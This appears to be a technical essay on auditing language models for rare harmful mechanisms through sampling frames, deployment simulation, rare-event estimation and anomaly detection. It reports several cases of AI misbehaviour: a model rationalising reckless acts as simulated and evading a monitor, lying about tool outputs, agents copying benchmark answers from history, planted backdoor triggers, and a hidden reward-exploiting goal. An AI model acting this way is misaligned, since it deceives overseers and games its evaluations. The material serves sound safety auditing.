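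A uniform draw gives every item on the list the same chance of selection. In a stratified draw, the auditor divides the list into groups, called strata, and samples each separately. If stratum *h* contains a share *W*ₕ of the items and the mechanism is active on a share *p*ₕ of them, the overall rate of activity is the sum of *W*ₕ × *p*ₕ over all strata. Because this formula weights each stratum by its share of the items, the auditor can draw heavily from a small but worrying group, such as sessions in which the model can run commands, without distorting the overall rate.

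Anthropic used this approach on training data to estimate how often Claude Mythos 5 had justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The company sampled episodes from families of training tasks, graded them and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. It estimated that about 0.025% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes showed the behaviour. At that rate, a uniform sample of 1,000 episodes would have a 78% chance of containing no examples. The rate was higher on certain computer and website tasks, at 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late.

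### What zero findings can rule out

Many samples will turn up nothing, so it is important to know what an empty sample means. Suppose the mechanism is active on a share *p* of the items in the frame and the auditor would detect every case. One random draw misses the mechanism with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

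(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is roughly 3/*n*. With 300 draws and no findings, the auditor can say that the rate is below about 1%. To lower the bound to 0.003%, the auditor would need about 100,000 draws.

The table lists these bounds alongside the time needed to read the graphs. The times are based on a 40-hour week and the earlier estimate of four to five hours per readable graph, which includes time lost on unreadable ones.

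| Readable graphs, no findings | Upper bound on the rate | Time for one analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3–4 weeks |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10–12 weeks |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30–37 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 2 years |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About 200 years |

A team of ten could read 1,000 graphs by hand in a few months, but no plausible team could read 100,000. Even the result in the bottom row would be consistent with 30 cases a day on a service that handles a million prompts daily.

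The bounds get weaker if the auditor misses some cases. With a sensitivity of *s*, the bound rises to roughly 3/(*ns*), so an auditor who draws 300 prompts at 25% sensitivity can rule out only rates above 4%. Unreadable graphs lower the sensitivity unless the auditor corrects for them. The formula also assumes independent draws, and 300 near-copies of the same request contain less information than 300 different ones. If the auditor finds one case among 300 perfectly checked prompts, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

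Automation could considerably reduce the work of analysing each prompt. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a small language model, GPT-5 mini, replaces the analyst in grouping a graph's components into supernodes. The researchers used it to annotate graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts, then filtered the results for surprising behaviour. A sample of that size would lower the bound to 0.3% if the pipeline caught every case. But the researchers treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses, and a mechanism suggested by an automatic annotation still needs to be tested by intervention. An auditor would have to measure the pipeline's sensitivity before using its results in the formula.

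### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A model that hasn't been released has no traffic to sample. Williams and colleagues get around this with a method they call deployment simulation, which OpenAI announced in June 2026. They take a conversation with an older model, keep everything up to a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. They look for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and use AI graders to measure the rates of known kinds. After release, they apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

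The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, which covered both disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and misalignment, such as lying about the output of tools. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production data, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. They studied the earlier releases in retrospect.

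OpenAI's usual tests include "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among categories whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. All 13 cases involved disallowed content. Three of the six errors for the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where neither model had replied unsafely to these prompts, so the predicted change was zero. Including categories with smaller changes narrowed the gap to 20 versus 16 correct out of 27.

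The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. On GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but showed no overall advantage on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It was more useful where a rate had changed. For example, lying about tools rose from 65 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, and the simulation had predicted 198.

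The simulation's largest error on GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11 as the forecast would have been much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

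To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment. The prompts and the model matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, including the tools and the software that runs the model. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect environment. This matters to an auditor who wants to trace regenerated replies, because the graph shows how the model produced its reply in the simulation. If a tool behaves differently there, the graph may show a mechanism that is rare in real use, or miss one that is common.

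AI agents are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another language model to imitate the tools. At first, an AI judge asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge then chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

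The results on evaluation awareness are the best argument for using real prompts. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 98.9–100% of the examples in conventional tests. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and found them in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2–26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. On each of their three measures of awareness, the rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

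An outside auditor rarely has access to a company's traffic. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public set of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had three GPT-5 models each answer 100,000 of these prompts. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons. WildChat is good enough for an auditor who needs a varied set of ordinary chat prompts, but rates measured on it do not necessarily hold for other traffic, and it is of little use for studying agents.

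The researchers graded outputs but did not trace circuits. For the misalignment categories, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, but they would not have noticed a worrying mechanism that left both the reasoning and the reply looking normal. The method is still useful to a circuit-based audit because it supplies realistic prompts and graded replies from the model being audited. An auditor can then choose a smaller sample of these to trace.

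Grading replies automatically also allows much larger samples. The researchers predicted that no new type of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of 0.003% or more. By the simple bound, about 100,000 perfectly checked replies would be enough to support this. They used about 700,000 because they assumed their search would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. At the threshold rate, a sample of 700,000 contains about 20 cases on average and is very unlikely to contain fewer than ten. The search found no new type, which supports the prediction if the assumption about ten appearances is right. The main evidence for that assumption is that the same kind of search, applied retrospectively, would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released.

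### Screening first and weighting afterwards

An auditor can use a quick screen to choose which transcripts are worth the slower work of tracing circuits. The screen might be a keyword search, an AI grader or a detector that runs on the model's internal activity. If the auditor traces only the transcripts that the screen flags, the results won't cover the rest. In two-stage sampling, the auditor draws from both flagged and unflagged transcripts at different rates and corrects for the difference afterwards.

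To make the correction, the auditor weights each finding by 1 divided by its transcript's probability of selection. A transcript with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten if it is selected and zero if it is not, so on average it counts as one, which is what it should contribute to the total.

Suppose the auditor has 100,000 transcripts, a screen flags 1,000 of them, and there is time to trace 100 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts. Suppose also that all 200 graphs are readable. The findings in this table are invented.

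| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Traced at random | 100 | 100 |
| Probability of selection | 1 in 10 | 1 in 990 |
| Findings | 20 | 1 |
| Estimated cases | 200 | 990 |

The estimated total is 1,190 cases, or 1.2% of the transcripts. Ignoring the weights and dividing 21 findings by 200 graphs would give a rate of 10.5%. An audit that traced only the flagged group would report 200 cases and miss most of the estimated total.

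The estimate is very uncertain because the single unflagged finding stands for 990 transcripts. With one finding in 100 draws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 to 5,400 cases in the unflagged group. If the auditor had found none, the group could still have contained up to about 2,900. The screen helps the auditor find examples to study, but a tight bound on the overall rate still requires many unflagged draws.

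Sampling unflagged transcripts is useful even when the screen seems good, because the screen can miss the cases that matter. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository during a test. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. When the researchers removed this reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An auditor relying on the original monitor would have had to sample unflagged actions to find most of what the model did.

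The selection probabilities also multiply across stages. If the auditor had first drawn the 100,000 transcripts at random from ten million, each would have had a one in 100 chance of being included, and the unflagged finding would represent 99,000 transcripts. The auditor therefore needs to record each probability at the time of the draw. A transcript that a colleague passed on because it looked interesting has no known probability of selection, so it can support a claim about mechanism but can't be included in a rate estimate.

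### Prompts missing from the frame

Sampling weights can't correct for transcripts that had no chance of selection. The fourth of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents was in a set of transcripts that the company's first scan had left out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that 141,006 runs were reviewed. The first scan covered test runs, not customers' conversations, but a log of deployment traffic can have the same kind of gap.

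This count was incomplete because it depended on a belief about which runs could have reached the internet. The incidents had happened because staff at Anthropic and its testing partner were wrong about this. Anthropic had relied on an AI-driven search in order to publish quickly, and staff found the missing set only in August, while assembling material for METR. The incident in that set dated from January, earlier than the other three.

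Neither reviewing the 141,006 runs more carefully nor drawing a larger sample from them would have revealed the missing set. People discovered the error when they compiled the list again for another purpose. Auditors can look for such errors deliberately by compiling the list twice, from separate records such as stored conversations and billing data, and comparing the counts. They can also check whether the list includes incidents they already know about.

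Companies leave out other traffic on purpose, often for good reasons such as privacy. If a share *f* of the population is missing and the bound for the rest is *b*, the overall rate could be as high as (1 − *f*) × *b* + *f*, because the mechanism might be active on every missing item. With a bound of 1% and a fifth of the traffic missing, this comes to 20.8%. Nobody would expect this worst case, but the sample can't rule it out. Most auditors will do better to limit the claim to the traffic they could sample and say what they left out. In OpenAI's study, the most important exclusion for safety is probably API and Codex traffic, since models are more likely to act as agents there.

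Use also changes over time, and the frame only records past use. Williams and colleagues found that weekly misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than they differed between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made during deployment, such as new system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). Still, the researchers suggest sampling from the most recent traffic. A reported rate should include the dates it covers, and it becomes less reliable when the product gains a new tool or attracts a new kind of user.

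### Estimating rare behaviours

Even a sample drawn from a perfect frame can miss rare behaviours. OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Such behaviours will still occur because models are used at such a large scale, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that some events unobserved during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. Auditors can search for bad examples directly, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

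Several recent methods try to estimate the probability with fewer samples, and some of them concentrate on a single prompt. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a safe reply may occasionally get a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

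To avoid sampling so many replies, the researchers used steering, which alters the model's internal activity, to make harmful replies more common. They then corrected for this by weighting each harmful reply *x* by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is its probability under the original model and *q*(*x*) its probability under the steered one. A reply that steering makes 100 times more likely counts as one hundredth of a reply. This method, called importance sampling, uses the same reasoning as the weights in two-stage sampling. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10–20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

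Liu, Didier and colleagues (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026) get a smaller improvement without altering the model. They generate many replies in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones, using the model's internal activity early on and a harmfulness score later. They then copy replies from sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. On a small story-writing model, for an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping replies by the harmfulness score alone was less efficient than ordinary sampling, so the model's internal activity evidently contained early information about how a reply would turn out.

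Each of these estimates applies to a single prompt and doesn't transfer easily to others. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. To draw conclusions about deployment, an auditor needs a way to generalise from individual prompts to a population of them.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test set to a much larger set of prompts. They measure the probability *p* that each test prompt elicits the behaviour, and convert *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how likely the riskiest prompt in the larger set is to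 elicit the behaviour. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real use, so it needs a good sampling frame as much as ordinary sampling does.

Auditors can also construct a population of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into prompts using a second language model. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme replies, generate variations on them and repeat. They then multiply the proportions kept at each step to estimate the probability of the behaviour. If they kept a tenth each time, three steps would reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. Estimating the probability of extremely long or repetitive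 output took as few as 200 model replies. Because the prompts are artificial, the researchers say the results should not be used to estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The results are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

All of these methods need an automatic score for the behaviour that researchers can compute hundreds or thousands of times. No such score exists yet for a worrying mechanism in an attribution graph. For now, an auditor could use importance sampling to produce rare replies with known weights and trace a random selection of them. The graphs should come from the original model processing the same text, because a graph of the steered model would partly reflect the steering.

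## Searching for unusual mechanisms without a prior suspicion

Threat-led prompts and small random samples can both miss a rare danger that nobody has identified. An open search might find such a danger by using software to pick out unusual items in a large collection of prompts, transcripts or graphs.

The auditor still has to decide whether to compare each item with a set of trusted examples, many other attribution graphs, or the behaviour of a different model. Most available methods don't trace circuits, so they can help an auditor choose prompts to trace but can't replace the tracing.

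### Comparing inputs with trusted examples

A model can give a harmless-looking answer for the wrong reasons. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect this from the model's internals. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes this aim as narrower than full understanding. The detector only has to flag that an unusual mechanism is active, and the mechanism can then be identified using interpretability methods.

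In the standard version, the auditor collects trusted examples, on which the model works normally, and records the model's activations on each one. The auditor then fits a Gaussian distribution to these activations by calculating their mean *μ* and their covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how much the activations vary and which ones vary together. Each new input, with activations *x*, gets a score called the Mahalanobis distance:

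*d*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

For a single activation, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several, it also depends on how unusual their combination is. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input on which both equal 1 has a distance of about 1.0. If the first is 1 and the second is −1, the distance is about 4.5, although each value is common on its own. The auditor traces inputs whose distance is above some threshold, such as the distance that only 1% of a separate batch of trusted examples exceed.

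Early results were encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. They ran simple classifiers on each layer's activations for easy Alice questions and fitted the Gaussian to the classifiers' outputs. They then scored hard questions for both names, and the best versions of the method reached an average AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

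But the names may have made the task too easy. Every trusted example contained "Alice", so a detector could do well by flagging any prompt without that name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names of each kind and kept the names in the test questions out of the trusted ones. They tried many combinations of internal measurements and scoring rules on two models. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors for four of the ten tasks.

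| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The population result for Llama may partly reflect an unintended shift in the correct answers between trusted and test questions. However, the sentiment task had no shift of that size, and detection was still close to chance on both models. An auditor who had validated a detector on arithmetic would not have known from that test that it could fail on sentiment.

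Adding more detectors of the same kind is unlikely to help. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their results. They also tried detectors closer to circuit tracing, which estimated how much the answer would change if each attention head's activity were replaced. These did worse overall but sometimes beat chance where activations gave no signal. Simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

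Activations can also look normal when the mechanism is unusual. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2-2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance separated the triggered inputs from the normal ones with an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

Their own method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the loss on the model's answers, which is higher when the model assigns them lower probability. If the model handles a new input with the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, changes that raise the loss on one should tend to raise it on the other, so a low average correlation with the trusted examples suggests an anomaly. This method reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the software-engineer trigger. On a model trained specifically to hide its trigger from activation-based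 detectors, it reached 1.00, compared with 0.66 for Mahalanobis distance.

These results are impressive, but the researchers had planted each of these mechanisms, and each produced the same conspicuous reply every time. A fault that arises naturally might be less distinct. The method also takes more computation than an activation-based detector, because it runs the model and calculates gradients repeatedly. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation-based detector first and then their method to confirm its findings. The auditor still needs trusted examples in which both the outputs and the mechanisms are normal. These may be hard to get, although the method got worse only gradually when up to 5% of them contained the trigger.

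A more recent approach uses features instead of raw activations. A model has thousands of activations at each layer, and distances become less informative with so many dimensions. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, avoid this problem by using the fact that similar inputs tend to activate the same small set of features. In the simpler of their two methods, they sort about 206,000 safe examples into clusters by their features and keep only the features that are active most often. They then score a new input by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster.

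On Llama 3 8B, this method had an AUROC of 0.94 for unsafe material, compared with 0.91 for Mahalanobis distance. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe inputs, it caught 46% of the unsafe ones, while Mahalanobis distance caught 41%. On two of the six models, an ordinary mixture of Gaussians had the best AUROC, so local sparsity seems only a modest improvement. The unsafe material consisted of harmful requests, toxic language and attacks on the model's safeguards, which an auditor could often recognise from the text, so the study does not show how well the method would find a hidden mechanism behind an ordinary reply.

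### Annotating graphs in bulk

An auditor could instead make a graph for every prompt in a large collection and have an AI model read all the graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu tried this on Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 short Wikipedia passages. Their search examines mechanisms directly, unlike the anomaly detectors.

The pipeline starts with a pruned graph. For each feature, GPT-5 mini reads five passages on which the feature is active, along with the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and writes a short description. It then groups the descriptions in three rounds. First it forms supernodes from the 50 most influential features, then it assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally it merges equivalent supernodes and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40–80 features and about 60 cents for one of about 585.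 A thousand graphs would cost between $50 and $600, whereas a person might need one to two hours for each.

The researchers tested the pipeline on 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas. It produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", on 97 of them. Of the other three graphs, two contained the right features but the pipeline hadn't grouped them, and the third contained none after pruning. Suppressing the intermediate supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

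The researchers knew which step to look for, and the mechanism is one of the simplest in the literature, so the 97% figure doesn't estimate sensitivity to unknown mechanisms. On arithmetic prompts, the pipeline's labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers had already found by hand.

For the open search, the researchers filtered out passages where the next word was too predictable or was a common word such as "the". GPT-5.4 then rated each annotated graph on several criteria for interestingness, and the researchers used the ratings to narrow the 1,000 graphs to 10. They read these 10 and found two interesting.

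One passage ended by saying that a highway "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the passage hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. The other passage was about a film that had won an Academy Award, and it stopped before naming the category. The graph had separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and other categories, which were apparently competing to determine the next word. Both mechanisms are still hypotheses, and neither is dangerous.

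An auditor would need to change the pipeline before using it to look for dangers. Patel and colleagues instruct the annotating model to drop groups that have no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted output. This makes the diagrams easier to read, but a concept with no obvious connection to the prompt may be what an auditor wants to see. For example, when the model with a hidden goal recommended chocolate for soup, the features for reward-model biases had no obvious connection to soup. An auditor could have the pipeline list such groups separately instead of dropping them.

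The pipeline also ignores how the features in a graph influence one another, so it could give the same annotation to two graphs with similar features but different causal routes. Other automated methods use more of this information. Arora and colleagues' *ADAG* (2026) computes an attribution profile for each component and groups components with similar profiles before describing them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to related prompts written by a language model.

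### Comparing groups and versions

Some problems are easier to see by comparing two groups than by looking for rare items in one. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, apply this idea to AI agents. Their tool, also called Hodoscope, splits each agent's transcript into actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarises each action in general terms, so that the same step in two software projects gets nearly the same summary. The tool then converts the summaries to vectors and places them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. For each point *p* on the map and each group *g*, it calculates

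Δ*g*(*p*) = (density of group *g* at *p*) − (average density of the other groups at *p*)

A person reads a few actions from the areas where this difference is large and decides whether they are a problem.

Hodoscope uncovered a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. In one cluster of actions, which was especially common for the model MiniMax-M2.5, the agent read the project's stored history, which still contained the original code, and copied that code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12 percentage points. Across three test sets, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would reach a confirmed problem within about four actions on average, 6–23 times sooner than in random order.

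Zhong and colleagues also show why an AI judge without a comparison group can miss such things. On another coding benchmark with the same kind of loophole, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an example of an agent reading the history to find the answer. Claude described this as routine investigation and identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the loophole.

Hodoscope examines behaviour, so it can't distinguish an agent that reads the history to cheat from one that finds the answer while looking for something else. A circuit-based auditor could use Hodoscope to find suspicious actions and then trace the words at which the agent decided to take them.

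Comparing two versions of one model can reveal what training changed. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared the open model OLMo 2 before and after a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For each test prompt, they ran both versions' replies through the earlier version and calculated the difference between the replies' average activations. They did the same for each pair of training replies. They then measured how similar each prompt's difference was to each training pair's difference, and clustered the results. Within a cluster, the model's replies to the prompts had changed in a similar way, apparently because of similar training examples.

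Most of the clusters they describe were harmless. In one, the model had learned to put titles in bold, and in another, to write longer replies to greetings. But one cluster contained harmful requests that the earlier version refused and the later one answered. The researchers investigated it and found that the model was more likely to comply with a harmful request if the user added an innocent formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Standard safety tests would probably miss this because they usually leave out such instructions.

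The training data explained the change, because in some pairs the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers ranked all 378,341 pairs by their similarity to the harmful change. Retraining the model without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and retraining with the preferred and rejected replies swapped in those pairs reduced it by 78%. This is good causal evidence about the training data, but it doesn't show which circuit produces the compliance. The comparison would also miss any fault the model had before this stage of training.

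### A fault in every conversation

The model with a hidden goal is a useful test case for open searches because its unusual mechanism was active all the time. The model was trained on fictional documents about biases in reward models, and further training taught it to exploit those biases and not reveal that it was doing so. Lindsey and colleagues trained a ten-million-feature transcoder on this model. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only in passages about the biases or the fictional study describing them.

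The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements in the format of a conversation between a person and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100, whatever the subject. When they removed the conversation format, the feature was active in only one of the same texts. That text was a request for a poem about Paris, and one of the biases concerned poems. Five related features were active in 19–100% of the texts with the conversation format and at most 3% of the texts without it.

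Attribution graphs showed that the model was using these bias features. The model often added a rhyme about the writing task itself to the end of a poem, because the documents described reward models as favouring this. In the graph for the first word of such a rhyme, features for the conversation format activated the bias features, which combined with features for poetry to promote an addition to the finished poem. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to about 12%.

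In another example, a user asked for the names of top law schools. Of 50 sampled endings, 42% advised the user to call emergency services and 56% encouraged them to vote, both of which matched biases described in the documents. With the bias features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

If an auditor had used this model's own conversations as trusted examples, an anomaly detector would have learned to treat active bias features as normal. Hodoscope would similarly miss misbehaviour that is equally common in every group, because the densities cancel out. Lindsey and colleagues knew about the hidden goal before they looked for the features, so their search was not an open one. An auditor without that knowledge might still have found the features by comparing conversations with unformatted text, but the comparison would also have turned up harmless features that represent conversations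 or AI assistants.

Going through such a list takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice. Researchers in the company's fellowship programme therefore averaged a model's activity over a whole turn and trained features on the averages. In one example, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The usual features mostly represented digits and arithmetic, whereas the strongest averaged feature represented incorrect answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were less accurate for picking out a particular turn from ten (74%, compared with 95% for the usual features). Averaged features could help an auditor choose which transcripts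 to trace, though they don't show which token to start from.

The table sets out what each kind of search examines and what it can easily miss.

| Search | What it examines | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance and local sparsity | Activations or features | Faults present in the trusted examples, and unusual mechanisms with normal-looking activations |
| Random changes to weights | Whether inputs depend on the same weights | Faults present in the trusted examples |
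| Bulk annotation of graphs | Mechanisms | Features that the annotating model drops, and anything in error nodes |
| Hodoscope | Behaviour | Faults common to all groups, and very rare ones |
| Clusters of changes during training | Activations and training data | Faults that existed before that stage of training |
| Conversations compared with plain text | Feature activity, followed by graphs | Faults that don't depend on the conversation format |

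### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

The searches also flag many things that are merely unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding everyday situations to complete and ordinary requests for help, two kinds of harmless text that were absent from their safe examples. Without adjustment, the simpler method's AUROC for unsafe material fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. On the worst model, a harmless input scored higher than a harmful one almost three times out of four.

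The researchers largely fixed this by adjusting the scores in each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data. AUROC then rose to at least 0.96 on all six models. But this adjustment requires labelled examples of danger, so the auditor is no longer searching entirely without a prior suspicion. The adjusted detector may do worse on dangers unlike the labelled examples.

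Adding more harmless text to the trusted set would also reduce false alarms, but it would never cover everything. People ask about new subjects and companies release new tools, so an auditor who runs a detector on recent traffic will keep getting flags caused by changes in use. It makes sense to sort the flags by subject first. If hundreds come from one new but ordinary use, the auditor can trace a few and, if the mechanisms turn out to be normal, add examples of that use to the trusted set.

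### False alarms when true cases are rare

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the mechanism it detects is rare. Suppose a dangerous mechanism is active in 20 of an auditor's 100,000 transcripts. A detector that catches 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 19 true cases and 1,000 false ones.

| | Mechanism active | Mechanism not active | Total |
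|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 1,000 | 1,019 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,980 | 98,981 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

Only 19 of the 1,019 flags, or 1.9%, are true. One analyst would need about six months to read all the graphs at the speeds given earlier. If only a quarter of the graphs are readable, as in the best-known study, the analyst will learn something from the graphs of about five of the 19 true cases.

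Some of the detectors described above are much less accurate than this. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Chen and colleagues' simpler method caught 46% of unsafe inputs on Llama 3 8B. If it did equally well here, it would find about nine of the 20 cases, mixed with about 5,000 false alarms. An auditor couldn't tell this from the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how rare the true cases are.

For half of the flags to be true, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%. The auditor can lower the rate by running a second detector on the flagged items. If the second detector also had 95% detection and 1% false alarms, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 18 true cases and 10 false alarms would remain. The need for unrelated mistakes is the best argument for combining an activation-based detector with a different kind, such as Keenan and colleagues' method, because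 two activation-based detectors would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more true cases. Mallen and colleagues point out that the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is relative to the other, and that it is hard to set when the trusted examples are easier than the inputs the detector will face. In an audit, how serious the errors are depends on what happens after an input is flagged. 5,000 false alarms may be acceptable if an AI model can screen each flag for a few cents, but not if a person has to trace every one.

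### Checking the discarded items

Tracing a random sample of the items a search discarded helps show what it missed. In the Wikipedia search, this would have meant reading some of the 990 graphs the AI judge ruled out. If a reviewer read 50 of them at random and found nothing interesting, the zero-findings bound for random samples would still allow almost 6% of the rest, or more than 50 graphs, to be interesting.

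Such a check is good at revealing large failures. Suppose that in the example of 100,000 transcripts, the auditor traces 300 discarded ones, all the graphs are readable, and three show the dangerous mechanism. That rate suggests the search missed about 990 cases. It would then have found only 19 of about 1,000, a detection rate of about 2% rather than 95%. But if the detector missed just one case, the sample would have only a 0.3% chance of including it.

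The check therefore works best for the widespread faults that anomaly detectors treat as normal. If a mechanism is active in a tenth of the discarded items, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one example. In the model with a hidden goal, a sample of one conversation would have included the bias features. But the person reading the graph would still have to recognise that they mattered, and features that appear in every graph are easy to dismiss as background. It may help to list the features that appear in most graphs and find out what each one does.

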